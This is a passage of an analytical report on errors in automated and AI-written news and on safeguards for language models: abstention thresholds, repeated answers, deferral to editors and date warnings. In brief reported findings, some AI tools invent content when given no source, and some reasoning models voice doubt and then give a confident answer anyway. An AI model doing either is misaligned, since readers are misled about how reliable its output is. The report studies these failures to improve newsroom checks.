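Lijo tested the effect of misplaced trust more directly, though on AI reviewers instead of people. The reviewer checked AI-written briefs containing nine figures from company filings. When Lijo told it the drafter's true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When he told it the rate was a tenth of the true one, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures and passed a wrong one in 22.5 per cent of the briefs. It missed these errors because it checked fewer figures, not because it was less able to spot a wrong one. The result can't be applied to human editors, but it is relevant to any newsroom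 that, like VG, has one model check another.

### When errors are rare

People are also worse at finding things they seldom see. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analyse an experiment in which 57 students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and normal ones. One group mostly saw sets of images in which 10 per cent of the cells were cancerous, and they knew the percentage. On average, they missed 51.1 per cent of the cancerous cells. Students missed fewer cancerous cells when these were more common, but raised more false alarms.

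When Epping and colleagues combined seven students' answers by majority vote, the vote missed even more of the rare cells than the average student did. If each person is right less than half the time, a majority is right even less often. Newsrooms don't usually vote on errors, since one editor's objection is enough to stop a story. But a second editor may help less than expected, because two people who both expect a clean text will tend to be less careful at the same time, and each may also count on the other to catch mistakes.

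Images of cells are very different from news stories, and a reporter knows their own article far better than a student knows blood cells. Still, Vold estimated a fault rate of one in ten for the AI summaries, the same as the rate in this experiment. If his reporters also missed half the faults, the true rate would be one in five, and half of the faults would reach readers. Most of those would be bad grammar, so readers might not report them.

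The paper also reports a partial remedy from a field experiment on an app where people label medical images. Workers received feedback on test images mixed in with the real ones. Raising the share of cancerous cells among the test images from 20 to 50 per cent led workers to miss fewer rare cells among the real ones. A newsroom could try something similar by planting known errors in some of the drafts that editors check, as long as it could reliably remove them afterwards.

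### Judgement that moves without a decision

The errors described so far are wrong statements or clumsy sentences, but an editor also decides what the story is about. In *FAccT-Checked*, a review of 209 publications and other records, Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026) argue that this judgement is passing to language models without any newsroom having decided that it should. They define editorial authority as the combination of the right to choose what gets published, recognition as a legitimate source of knowledge, and responsibility for the result. They argue that models increasingly make the choices for which journalists remain responsible.

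One proposed reason editors miss automated errors is that a model can imitate a newspaper's house style. In a newsroom, text that follows the style has normally been edited already, so journalists reasonably take it as a sign of quality. In AI text, the style is no evidence of accuracy, because the model produces it whether or not the facts are right. CNET's compound-interest explainer had the same problem.

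They also point out that substantially rewriting an AI draft often takes more mental effort than writing from scratch. A journalist short of time therefore tends to fix sentences and leave the angle alone. This matters most when the angle is wrong. If an AI draft of the Harrow Bend earthquake story opens with the magnitude, an editor may correct the distance to the town and never ask whether the story should lead with the magnitude.

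The review is interpretive. Much of its evidence comes from research on how people use computers in general, and it doesn't measure how many editorial decisions have shifted. The shift is also sometimes deliberate. Reisjå and Løvlie interviewed nine managers and journalists at four Norwegian news organisations during the 2025 election year, and found that VG required its journalists to run any new idea through an AI service before discussing it with a colleague. This policy puts a model's opinion ahead of a human one when journalists are deciding what is worth covering. However, all four organisations required a person to approve AI-generated content before publication, with any exceptions clearly marked.

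### Noticing what is missing

Human checks are most needed, and most difficult, when an event is unexpected. If the bridge at Harrow Bend has fallen, an editor who lives in the town has probably already heard and can see within seconds what is wrong with the automated earthquake story. In Lijo's terms, κ depends on the editor as much as on the error. For an editor in another city who can only compare the story with the earthquake notice, κ is infinite, so ten more minutes with the notice would not help.

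ESPN's editor may have been in that position with the report that left out Alex Morgan's farewell. AI checkers seem to find omissions hard too. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. The systems may have caught other omissions, and psychology papers differ from match reports, but the result suggests that adding more checkers of the same kind is a poor way to find out what a text has left out.

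Editors need time to check what else happened that day, and an unexpected event may well leave them less of it. If a bridge collapses, everyone at the local paper will be covering the collapse, so an automated two-sentence earthquake story is likely to be checked more quickly than any other story that day.

A good record on ordinary days can make editors less careful. Lijo calculates that to be 95 per cent confident that a system's error rate is below 0.85 per cent, someone has to fully check 352 drafts and find no errors. Bergens Tidende produces that many summaries in about three weeks. But the result would apply only to the kind of story in the sample, and three quiet weeks might not include any event the software wasn't built for. An editor would then have good reason to trust the next routine story, but almost no reason to trust the first unusual one.

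Editors also need to keep up their own knowledge of the news. Newsrooms depend on human expertise to catch the software's errors, but heavy use of the software may erode that expertise, a problem Reisjå and Løvlie call the "GenAI Catch-22". Their interviews support this as a risk but don't measure a decline, and one interview points the other way. The Dagbladet journalist said that he spent much less time than before on rewriting other outlets' stories and so had more for his own. He will be better at spotting what an automated story has missed if he uses that time to call people and go to places, but probably worse if the newspaper has him approve more drafts instead.

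## How errors were found, counted and corrected

The Associated Press could tell better than most newsrooms how often its software made errors, because people checked every story at the start. Lou Ferrara, the AP editor in charge, began testing in December 2012, according to *AP uses automation to increase story output tenfold*. When the AP announced its automated earnings stories in June 2014, it promised to check each one from July. Five reporters compared the drafts with the companies' press releases, checking for errors from spelling mistakes to faulty calculations. They logged the errors and sent them to the software supplier, Automated Insights, which adjusted the program, as The Verge reported in January 2015.

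The AP's first automated stories appeared in mid-July. Soon after, Ferrara said "the tap isn't fully open yet," according to Poynter's *AP's robot-written stories have arrived*. In October, the AP began sending out the stories without anyone reading them first. Poynter (2014) reported that the AP had expected to produce 4,400 stories a quarter, but output settled at about 3,000. Reporters updated or followed up on about 120 of those.

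Comparing drafts with press releases was a good method because it could reveal a wrong number in the feed or a fault in the template. But companies report once a quarter, so the checks covered only about one round of results. An event that affects one story in 3,000 has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in a full round of 3,000 stories, and the AP was probably publishing fewer than that while people still read every story.

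### From 7 per cent to 1 per cent

In *Automated earnings stories multiply*, Philana Patterson, who oversaw the project in the newsroom, told White that testing had revealed "a fair number of errors". By early 2015, she said, mistakes were rare and the AP had "far fewer errors" than when people wrote the stories. Automated Insights, which was selling its software, used the same phrase in a press release that Poynter (2015) reprinted. Ferrara later told Graefe, for the Tow Center guide to automated journalism, that the error rate had fallen from about 7 per cent to about 1 per cent, mostly because software doesn't make typos or transpose digits.

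It is easy to believe that errors fell, since automation removes typing errors. The size of the drop is harder to judge because none of these accounts defines an error, gives the counts behind the percentages or mentions an outside audit.

Error rates depend heavily on what counts as an error. Stray reproduces a table of eight newspaper accuracy studies from 1936 to 2005, which found errors in 41 to 61 per cent of stories. In the largest study, the people quoted in the stories judged their accuracy. Short earnings reports give a writer less to get wrong than local news does, but a human error rate of 7 per cent still suggests that the AP used a narrower definition of error.

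Patterson said that almost all the remaining errors came from numbers entered wrongly at the start, and Ferrara also blamed the source data. If the AP left some of these errors out of its count because they were the supplier's fault, its reported error rate would be lower than the rate readers encountered. Patterson's description also doesn't obviously cover the Netflix error six months later, which could have happened even if every number in the feed was correct.

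A lower error rate doesn't mean fewer errors. Seven per cent of 300 stories is 21, while 1 per cent of 3,000 is 30. That increase is acceptable for ten times as many stories. But at least 2,700 of the automated stories were additional, so the percentages don't compare people and software on the same work.

### How an average hides the rare cases

Even a perfectly measured rate of 1 per cent could hide frequent failures on unanticipated events, as in the example of the program that always wrote "Memphis". The overall rate is an average:

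overall error rate = (share of ordinary stories × their error rate) + (share of surprises × their error rate)

Suppose that 10 of the 3,000 stories in a quarter involve something the software wasn't built for, and that it gets eight of them wrong.

| Stories | Number | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2,990 | 22 | 0.7% |
| Involving a surprise | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| All | 3,000 | 30 | 1% |

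An average like this is also a poor guide to what the newsroom should fix. Halving the errors in ordinary stories would lower the overall rate to 0.63 per cent, while correcting all eight stories about surprises would lower it only to 0.73 per cent, even though those eight may have done the most harm.

A random audit would probably not reveal the problem. If ten of the 3,000 stories involve surprises and an editor thoroughly checks 300 chosen at random, there is about a 35 per cent chance that the sample contains none of the ten. Most other samples would contain only one or two, too few to estimate an error rate. Even checking all ten would hardly be enough. If the software had handled every one correctly, its true error rate on such events could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

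A newsroom can measure errors better by counting those in unusual stories separately. Each quarter, it could check the 100 stories with the rarest values and report their error rate alongside the average. This sample would include most stock splits, but it would miss unexpected events that don't show up in the data.

### Who noticed

In most cases where the discoverer is known, someone outside the newsroom spotted the error. After the Los Angeles Times reported a false earthquake in Santa Barbara, the rival site LAist explained the mistake and noted that daily life had carried on as usual. California's fire agency told the Sacramento Bee that the Ventura County fire it had reported didn't exist. Another technology site found CNET's arithmetic errors, and a reader searched for the invented words attributed to Pierre Poilievre.

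Columbia Journalism Review's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) describes how people who had been misquoted learned of it from a stranger. Menno van den Bos, a Dutch freelancer, suspected that an article in the Dutch press about one of the magazine's issues contained AI-generated inaccuracies, so he contacted the magazine. The journalist responsible later apologised for using AI to fabricate quotations.

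These people had something to compare the story with, such as their own experience or a transcript, or at least a reason to be suspicious. Readers seldom have either when a story leaves something out or includes a plausible invention. ESPN's omission was easy to notice because thousands of people knew that Alex Morgan had retired, but if a report on a sixth-division match left out a player's retirement, only the players would know.

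Noticing is also only the start. An error reaches the public record if several things happen in turn:

recorded errors = errors made × chance that someone notices × chance that they report it × chance that the newsroom publishes a correction

Research on human-written news suggests that few errors are reported and even fewer are corrected. The journalism professor Scott Maier asked people quoted in newspaper articles to check those articles, and they found 2,615 factual errors, according to The Wilson Quarterly. Only 130 of these people asked for a correction, and only four got one. Maier (2009) adds in *Our process for online corrections needs serious correcting* that most US newspaper journalists nevertheless believed that a correction "always" followed a detected error. Automated stories may well do worse, because an earnings report written from a data feed quotes nobody who might check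 it.

Different kinds of error also pass through these steps at different rates, so a list of known errors gives a distorted picture of how common each kind is. Suppose a program makes 100 glaring mistakes with figures, 100 plausible inventions and 100 omissions, and people notice 40 of the first, five of the second and two of the third. Glaring mistakes would then make up 85 per cent of the known errors but only a third of all errors.

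The AP's published corrections fit this account. Poynter (2018) counted 149 in a month when the agency was publishing about 2,000 stories a day, or roughly one correction for every 400 stories. Ferrara had estimated an error rate four times as high for the automated earnings stories alone. Those stories may have been less accurate than the rest of the AP's output, but it is more likely that most errors never led to a correction. Corrections are therefore good evidence that a kind of error occurs, but not of how often. The Sacramento Bee removed a faulty AI-written line without a notice, so a count of corrections would miss that error.

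### What the trackers include

The trade publication Press Gazette has kept a public list of AI mistakes in journalism since 2026. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, describes the list as a round-up of "the main examples" and asks readers to email any that are missing. The April version, also by Tobitt, starts with CNET in January 2023, so it leaves out the first decade of newsroom automation, including the Quakebot and Netflix errors.

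None of the eleven entries for June to October 2026 concerns software getting an event wrong. They include a writer who impersonated a real science journalist, an opinion article that broke the Financial Times's rules, and a Bristol Live post on Facebook that ended with ChatGPT offering to write more headlines. Leftover chatbot text is easy to spot, which is probably one reason it appears so often on the list, so the list can't show whether deception about who wrote what is the main problem.

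In one entry from May, the Danish newspaper Berlingske had to remove seven paragraphs of an article and correct two quotations. The reporter had used an AI tool to summarise what experts had said in an earlier article, but that article was never included in the input. This was an ordinary human mistake, but it was an unanticipated event for the tool, which made up results instead of reporting that it had nothing to summarise.

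The AI Incident Database covers all uses of AI, and people maintain it by hand. By 2024 it held more than 750 incidents, based on over 3,000 reports from other sources (*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, 2024). *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) contains the current rules for entries. Each entry needs a specific event, documented harm or near harm, and an AI system without which the harm would probably not have happened in the same way. The database records public allegations, and its editors don't rule on whether they are true.

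These rules are sensible for a catalogue of harm, but they exclude much of the evidence of how systems handle surprises. Editors usually leave out a wrong chatbot answer that nobody relied on, and they class a study that finds thousands of faulty answers as a general "issue" unless it identifies particular events. They also leave out most cases where a built-in safeguard worked as intended, because there is normally no incident to record when, for example, a hold rule stops a false earthquake story. The database can therefore contain many failures of newsroom software and almost none of its successes, so nobody can use it to calculate how often a safeguard works.

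Coverage is uneven even for events that seem to qualify. The AI Incident Database's *Los Angeles Times* page lists one incident, a 2025 feature that allegedly produced a defence of the Ku Klux Klan. It doesn't list the newspaper's false 2017 report of a magnitude 6.8 earthquake. The database does have an entry for ESPN's match report that left out Morgan, though a false earthquake report could surely do more harm. The database's contents depend partly on which cases people submit.

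### Correcting a rule, a story and an answer

Fixing a fault in a template once corrects every later story that uses it. The AP relied on this when it logged errors, since a bug that a reporter found in one company's story could affect hundreds of others.

Finding the faulty rule can take longer than fixing it. In 2016 Graefe and other researchers ran a website that published 21,928 automated posts about forecasts of the US presidential election, with no human review. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Computational Campaign Coverage* (2017), an error could come from the websites that provided the data, from the transfer of the data or from the text rules, and different people were responsible for each. The team also reused sentences across several types of story, which spread mistakes from one type to another. Even small changes needed a programmer from the supplier.

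When the team fixed an error in the algorithm, it left the published posts unchanged so that visitors could see how the system developed. Leaving them unchanged was reasonable for an experiment, but a newspaper that did the same would be keeping false stories online while it improved its software. The team never measured the error rate but expected it to be high, especially at the beginning.

A newspaper can add a correction to its own page, but copies on other sites are harder to fix. In July 2017 the AP reported that the Ukrainian journalist Volodymyr Volovodyuk had been beaten to death. He had survived, and the agency corrected the story six days later. The following year, Poynter found the uncorrected version still on the sites of several newspapers and broadcasters. More than half of the 149 stories it counted were also still online somewhere in uncorrected form. Poynter suggested adding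 code to each copy that would check the agency's version and display a notice if the story had changed.

A chatbot's answer goes to one person, so there is no published page to correct. The next person may get a different answer, and someone who has closed the conversation won't see a later notice. A company that keeps its users' conversations could in principle find everyone who received a particular false answer and write to them. But it would first have to identify the false answers, which are worded differently each time, and decide that a mistake about the news was worth a message.

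It is also harder to tell whether a repair has worked in a chatbot than in a template. A programmer can run the old data through the corrected template and look at the result. A chatbot that gives a false answer one time in 20 will often give a correct one when an editor checks. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is now below one in 20, the editor would have to ask 59 times and get no false answers. A later change to the model or its search system could bring the error back.

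Correcting the original article helps chatbots that search the web, because they may fetch the new version, though they may also fetch an uncorrected copy. A model that learned the false version in training keeps it until the company retrains or replaces the model, or until a search finds more accurate information.

The public record shows more of what publishers have asked AI companies to do about errors than of what the companies have offered. The broadcasters' study of October 2025 came with a list of the kinds of error that the EBU and BBC thought companies needed to monitor and fix. The EBU also said that it and its members were pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on the integrity of information. In July 2026, at an event in Geneva alongside United Nations talks on AI, it was still asking for "concrete, and enforceable accountability", Advanced Television reported. Publishers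 with licensing deals, such as the AP's with OpenAI, may have a contact at the company, but the EBU probably would not have kept asking if its members had found the existing arrangements adequate.

The BBC's complaint to Apple got a result, but those false alerts carried the BBC's name and readers could share screenshots of them. Publishers also have a strong reason to care about less visible errors. BBC research, as described by the security association ASIS, found that people of all ages hold the news source named in an AI summary at least partly responsible for its mistakes.

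### Errors and press freedom

In a May 2024 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the media scholar Mike Ananny argues that newsrooms lose part of their freedom when they can't learn from their own errors. His idea of press freedom is broader than the usual one, protection from governments. In his view, the press has always depended on technologies and other institutions as well as journalists, so its freedom includes being able to understand and change the systems it works with. An important test of that freedom is whether a newsroom can trace a mistake, decide whether it matters and change whatever caused it.

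With generative AI, the cause of an error may lie in training data or in another company's model, which journalists can't see or change. Ananny calls the ability to do so "recursive press freedom". The term comes from Chris Kelty's work on groups that can maintain and redesign what holds them together, such as an online forum whose members run its software. Large newspapers may be able to build their own AI tools, but few small ones can, so small newspapers would lose more of this freedom. Ananny also worries about minor faults in output that journalists accept as good enough. These faults would never lead to a correction, but they could lower the quality of the news if many newsrooms used similar tools.

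The New York Times could correct the article containing the false Poilievre quotation and remind reporters to check quotations, but it didn't explain in its public account why the AI tool presented a summary as a transcript. If the paper doesn't know why, it can only avoid the tool or check all its output.

Other examples support Ananny's argument less well. Ananny lists the Gannett sports story with its unfilled slots for team mascots among the mistakes of generative AI, but that looks like a template fault, which a programmer could find and fix in minutes. The AP didn't own its earnings software or its data, yet it learned much from its errors because its reporters could see them and the supplier acted on the error log. Ananny's ideal of a press that can change its tools "without needing outsiders" therefore seems too demanding. A newsroom would have much of the same control under a contract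 that guaranteed it error reports and advance notice of changes, and required the supplier to respond.

Ananny's definition of the freedom is also a problem. It includes the power to ignore mistakes as well as to fix them, so a newsroom that never corrects anything could still be free as long as it had the choice. That may be consistent as a theory of autonomy, but readers need corrections, and the essay itself cites a study of 2,700 flawed newspaper stories in which only 11 per cent received one. Ananny's practical claim that nobody can repair a fault they can't trace is more useful to those readers.

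Tracing a fault doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. In May 2015, waves from earthquakes in Japan and Alaska led the USGS to report three earthquakes in northern California that had not happened, with magnitudes from 4.8 to 5.5. Quakebot, the Los Angeles Times's own program, wrote a story about each, and the newspaper published all three. The USGS was already counting tweets containing the word "earthquake", and for these alerts the count was zero per minute. In a January 2016 guide, Graefe suggested that Quakebot check that number before publishing. Seventeen months later, the newspaper reported the 1925 earthquake as if it had just happened.

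## Which newsroom safeguards carry over to language models

Most of the safeguards that newsrooms built around template software have a counterpart for language models. The original safeguards were usually reliable because a program could check a data field, which the counterparts often lack.

| Newsroom safeguard | Closest counterpart for a language model |
|---|---|
| NTB's software writes nothing about exceptional matches | A company blocks a topic or switches off a feature |
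| The AP checks for extreme changes in share prices | The system estimates whether its answer is right, or whether the question is unusual |
| The Times checks that data carry today's date | The system searches the web before answering |
| Bayerischer Rundfunk shows the previous day's figures with a warning | The system states its knowledge cutoff |
| Reuters runs duplicate systems | The model answers twice, or another source confirms the answer |
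| Klackspark alerts a reporter | The system passes the question to a person |
| AP reporters checked every automated story for the first few months | The company gives a new model to a few users first |

Estimating whether an answer is right is the most general of these methods, because nobody has to name a topic or event in advance. It works much like a hold rule, but uses the model's own confidence instead of a data field.

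### Answering only above a threshold

The idea is older than language models. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, traces it to a rule that Chow published in 1970. The system estimates p, the probability that its answer is right, and answers only if p is above a threshold. To choose the threshold, suppose a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. Answering beats abstaining on average when

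p − (1 − p) × L > 0, or p > L ÷ (1 + L)

The threshold is 0.5 if an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, and 0.9 if it does nine times as much harm.

Suppose a chatbot gets 1,000 questions and its confidence is well calibrated, so that 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are right.

| Confidence | Questions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 380 | 20 |
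| 80% | 300 | 240 | 60 |
| 60% | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| 30% | 100 | 30 | 70 |

Here is what happens with no threshold and with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9.

| Threshold | Answered | Right | Wrong | Error rate | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 770 | 230 | 23% | 540 | −1,300 |
| 0.5 | 900 | 740 | 160 | 17.8% | 580 | −700 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 380 | 20 | 5% | 360 | 200 |

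Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 prevents 140 wrong answers but withholds 360 right ones. This tradeoff is bad for pub-quiz questions but probably good for election results.

Researchers plot this trade-off as a risk–coverage curve, with the share of questions answered along the bottom and the error rate up the side. Here the curve rises from 5 per cent when the chatbot answers 40 per cent of the questions to 23 per cent when it answers them all. If the chatbot's confidence were unrelated to whether it was right, the curve would be flat at 23 per cent, and a stricter threshold would reduce the number of answers without making the remaining ones more accurate.

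### Confidently wrong about new events

Now suppose 40 of the 400 questions in the top group concern facts that have changed since the knowledge cutoff, such as who leads NATO. The chatbot gives the old answer to all 40 with 95 per cent confidence, and everything else stays the same.

| Threshold | Answered | Ordinary errors | Outdated answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 228 | 40 | 26.8% |
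| 0.5 | 900 | 158 | 40 | 22% |
| 0.9 | 400 | 18 | 40 | 14.5% |

The stricter threshold removes 140 ordinary errors but none of the outdated answers, so outdated answers rise from 20 per cent of all errors to 69 per cent. A company that tracked only the overall error rate would think the threshold was working well.

The high confidence is an expected result of training. Text from before October 2024 almost always presents Jens Stoltenberg as the head of NATO, so a model trained on that text should give his name a high probability. Calibration measured on one set of questions may not hold for others. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 80 per cent of the days with an 80 per cent forecast, but may not stay calibrated if the climate changes.

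Moon's experiments suggest that even a modest change of subject can affect how well a threshold applied outside the model works. Moon used a separate prompt to ask the model whether its answer was correct, and a program adjusted the resulting probability using questions with known answers. When those questions came from the same set as the test questions, the method beat a simple instruction to answer or abstain at a threshold of 0.5. When they came from a different set of trivia questions, it did worse than the simple instruction at a threshold of 0.75. Neither set was about the news, where the change of subject would presumably be greater.

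### Do models follow a threshold?

Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that ordinary tests reward guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's own models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, so a ranking by accuracy puts it first. But o4-mini is the worse source of information, because it answers almost everything and gets more than three-quarters of its answers wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors.

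One proposed remedy is to state the scoring rule in the question, for instance that abstaining earns 75 per cent of the credit for a right answer. A model should then answer only if it is more than 75 per cent likely to be right. When Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were tested this way, all four abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At thresholds of 75 and 90 per cent, each scored lower than a program that always abstains.

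Smaller models may not respond to the threshold at all. Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 per cent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, some versions, on up to 40 per cent of the questions, made decisions that no consistent rule could produce, such as abstaining at a low threshold but answering at a higher one.

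To check whether the models just couldn't estimate their chances, Moon told them the probability that a proposed answer was right and asked whether to give it. On a scale where following the threshold scores 1 and ignoring it scores 0, the average was 0.037. The models responded to the option of abstaining but hardly at all to the odds. An editor who adds "don't answer if unsure" to a prompt may therefore get far fewer answers without filtering out the ones most likely to be wrong.

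Leading models have become much better at declining. For a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, told models to answer only if confident. Their main score is

100 × (right answers − wrong answers) ÷ all questions

In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score of 36 models, 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. A program that abstained from every question would have scored zero and come fourth. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, 39 per cent, but it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining on 81 per cent of the questions it didn't get right.

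Claude Fable 5.2 currently ranks first in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79 per cent. The difference means that it answered about 12 per cent of the questions wrongly. That is a large improvement, particularly since the new version of the test leaves out questions that had become too easy. But the model still gave a wrong answer to more than half of the 21 per cent of questions it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon did so for only 4 per cent of the questions it didn't get right, the lowest share on the list, so a model can learn to hold back most of its bad guesses.

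It isn't clear how much of this progress applies to news. The models have no web search in this test, and people could have answered more than 98 per cent of the original questions before 2025. A model can therefore do very well by recognising when it hasn't learned an obscure fact, without having to notice that something it did learn is out of date.

### Detecting an unusual question

A program can flag an unusual number of goals by checking how far it is from the usual numbers, but text has no such scale. A program could add up how improbable a language model finds each word of a question and flag questions with a high total. This would probably catch gibberish and very odd phrasing, but it would also flag ordinary questions that contain rare surnames. The question "Is the bridge at Harrow Bend open?" contains nothing rare apart from the name of the town, and its total would be the same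 whether or not the bridge is still standing.

Estimating how often surprises will occur is easier than recognising one. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* uses Alan Turing's method, in which the share of observations that have occurred exactly once approximates the chance that the next will be something new. Suppose an agency sorts its last 3,000 earnings stories by the reason for the result, and 30 have a reason that occurred only once. About 1 per cent of the next stories should then have a reason not found in those 3,000. If the next quarter resembles the last, the agency knows roughly how much editing time to set aside, but not which stories will need it.

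Asking the model to spot the problem itself has had mixed results. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that have no proper answer. Some rest on a false premise, and others leave out a necessary detail or have an answer that changed after training. A caveat or a request for more information counted as abstaining. A small language model marked the responses and was right 88 per cent of the time on a sample that people had also marked, so small differences between models mean little.

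Some of the questions were mathematics and science problems with everything before the final question deleted. The missing text is similar to an empty field in a data feed, which a template program can detect every time. The language models often made up the missing information and answered anyway. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24 per cent less on average than the models they were built from.

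Those models are old now, and later scores on AA-Omniscience suggest that current ones decline more readily. But it may still be useful to know that the reasoning models often expressed doubt while working on a problem and then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that such models have internal signals of whether a problem can be solved, but their answers don't reflect them. A monitor could read the reasoning or the internal signals instead of relying on the final answer. But when Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubts in the reasoning as abstentions, false alarms increased, especially for a model whose training encouraged it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work.

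A simpler remedy was a standing instruction describing when a model shouldn't answer. It increased abstention without significantly increasing false alarms. Like a list of hold rules, though, the instruction covered only the kinds of problem its writers had thought of.

### Dates and searches

The Times could compare the date in its data with the calendar, but questions to a chatbot usually don't include a date, and Wired's question about Maduro didn't. The nearest equivalent is a rule requiring the chatbot to search whenever its answer might have changed since training.

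A simple formula for "might have changed" is

chance that a fact is still true = e^(−time since the cutoff ÷ average time between changes)

Suppose countries change leaders every four years on average. Fifteen months after its cutoff, a model should put the chance that a leader who was in office at the cutoff is still there at only 73 per cent. If it had to search whenever its confidence was below 90 per cent, it would search before saying that Maduro was president. This rule relies only on how often leaders lose office, for whatever reason, so it works even if nobody foresees a military raid.

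The formula doesn't help with things that almost never change. If a road bridge collapses once in a hundred years, the chance that the one at Harrow Bend fell within those 15 months is about 1 per cent, so the chatbot would say it was still standing. To catch the collapse, the chatbot would have to run a search for nearly every question, except perhaps those about arithmetic and ancient history.

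Better general knowledge doesn't seem to help models notice that a fact is out of date. Kirichenko and colleagues asked models questions whose answers had changed since the models were trained, where the right response was to abstain. Models that did better on the other questions in the same dataset tended to do worse on these.

AI companies have done the most about this for elections. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* describes tests of whether its models start a web search. Testing this separately is sensible because a model that fails to search may still answer correctly from memory. Bernard's *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (2026) reports that OpenAI arranged to get election results for the United States and Brazil from the AP. This gives the chatbot a structured feed, which makes the old checks on dates and totals possible again. But somebody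 has to set up the feed beforehand and maintain it. Perplexity opened an election hub with AP data in November 2024, and it was no longer active by June 2026.

Some questions also can't be answered however well a model searches, as Kalai and colleagues point out. Most questions about breaking news are like this for the first few minutes, because the answers aren't online yet.

### Old information with a warning

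France called a snap election in the summer of 2024. Claude's training data ended in April, so it couldn't give the new dates. Anthropic added the knowledge cutoff to the model's standing instructions and to a banner that users saw with election questions. Anthropic planned a similar banner for the 2026 US midterms that would warn users the answer might be out of date and link to a voting-information service.

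The banner is more specific than the note under every Quakebot story, but it appears on every answer about a subject, whether or not that answer is old. Bayerischer Rundfunk could limit its warning to days when the new figures looked wrong. A chatbot can do the same only if it can detect which of its answers are doubtful.

The way chatbots phrase their answers is a poor guide to whether those answers are correct. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3 per cent of wrong answers expressed no doubt. Answers that expressed doubt were wrong 64 per cent of the time, and those that did not were wrong 40 per cent of the time. Given one right and one wrong answer, someone judging by the wording would identify the wrong one 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Some questions did not specify their subject, and only 27 of 471 attempts to answer them mentioned the omission or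 stated an assumption.

CJR also objects that general warnings make users responsible for anticipating a fault they can't see. It argues that a company advertising real-time search shouldn't excuse itself by reminding people that chatbots may be out of date.

A date inside the answer would be more useful than a banner. "Maduro was president in September 2024, and I have not checked since" would have been true on the day of the raid, as on any other day. The date adds a few words and doesn't require the model to detect anything unusual. Perplexity's answer included such a date but still denied the invasion.

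### A second answer from the same model

Kalai and colleagues also tested the language-model version of duplicate systems. The model answers a question twice, independently, and compares the answers. If they agree, it gives the first, and otherwise it abstains. The percentages below are for the SimpleQA questions without a printed scoring rule. The shares of wrong answers follow from the published accuracy and net scores.

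| Model | Right, one answer | Right, with the check | Wrong, one answer | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors in three of the four models. It also lowered the accuracy scores of all four, so the researchers think companies have little incentive to adopt it under the usual scoring.

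The check works because a model that is guessing tends to give a different answer each time. The chance that two independent answers agree on something wrong is the sum of the squares of the wrong answers' probabilities. If a model picks someone's birthday evenly from the 364 wrong dates, two guesses will match on average once in 364 tries. But a model that names the former head of NATO as the current one 95 per cent of the time will do so twice in a row about 90 per cent of the time, and the check would then treat the wrong answer as well confirmed.

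The two answers can both be wrong for the same reason, like the ShakeAlert sensors that shared one communications fault. A model from another company may not help much either if it was trained on mostly the same web pages up to about the same date. Confirmation has to come from a source that can have information about the new event, such as that morning's news reports, an official results page or a phone call.

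### Learning when to ask a person

Klackspark's rule for alerting a reporter depends only on the match. A better rule would also consider whether the reporter is likely to know more than the software. In learning to defer, developers train a system to make this comparison. The system should pass on a case when

chance that the person is right − cost of asking > chance that the model is right

To learn when to hand a case to a person, the system needs past cases that record the model's answer, the person's answer and the correct answer. For each new case, it then estimates how likely the model and the person each are to be right. Some versions train the model at the same time, so that its training can focus on the cases it will keep.

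Suppose asking an editor in Harrow Bend costs the equivalent of five percentage points of accuracy.

| Question | Model right | Editor right | Fixed threshold of 0.75 | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who won the council seat? | 70% | 95% | Ask | Ask |
| What does this Latin term mean? | 70% | 60% | Ask | Answer |
| Is the road bridge open? | 90% | 99% | Answer | Ask |

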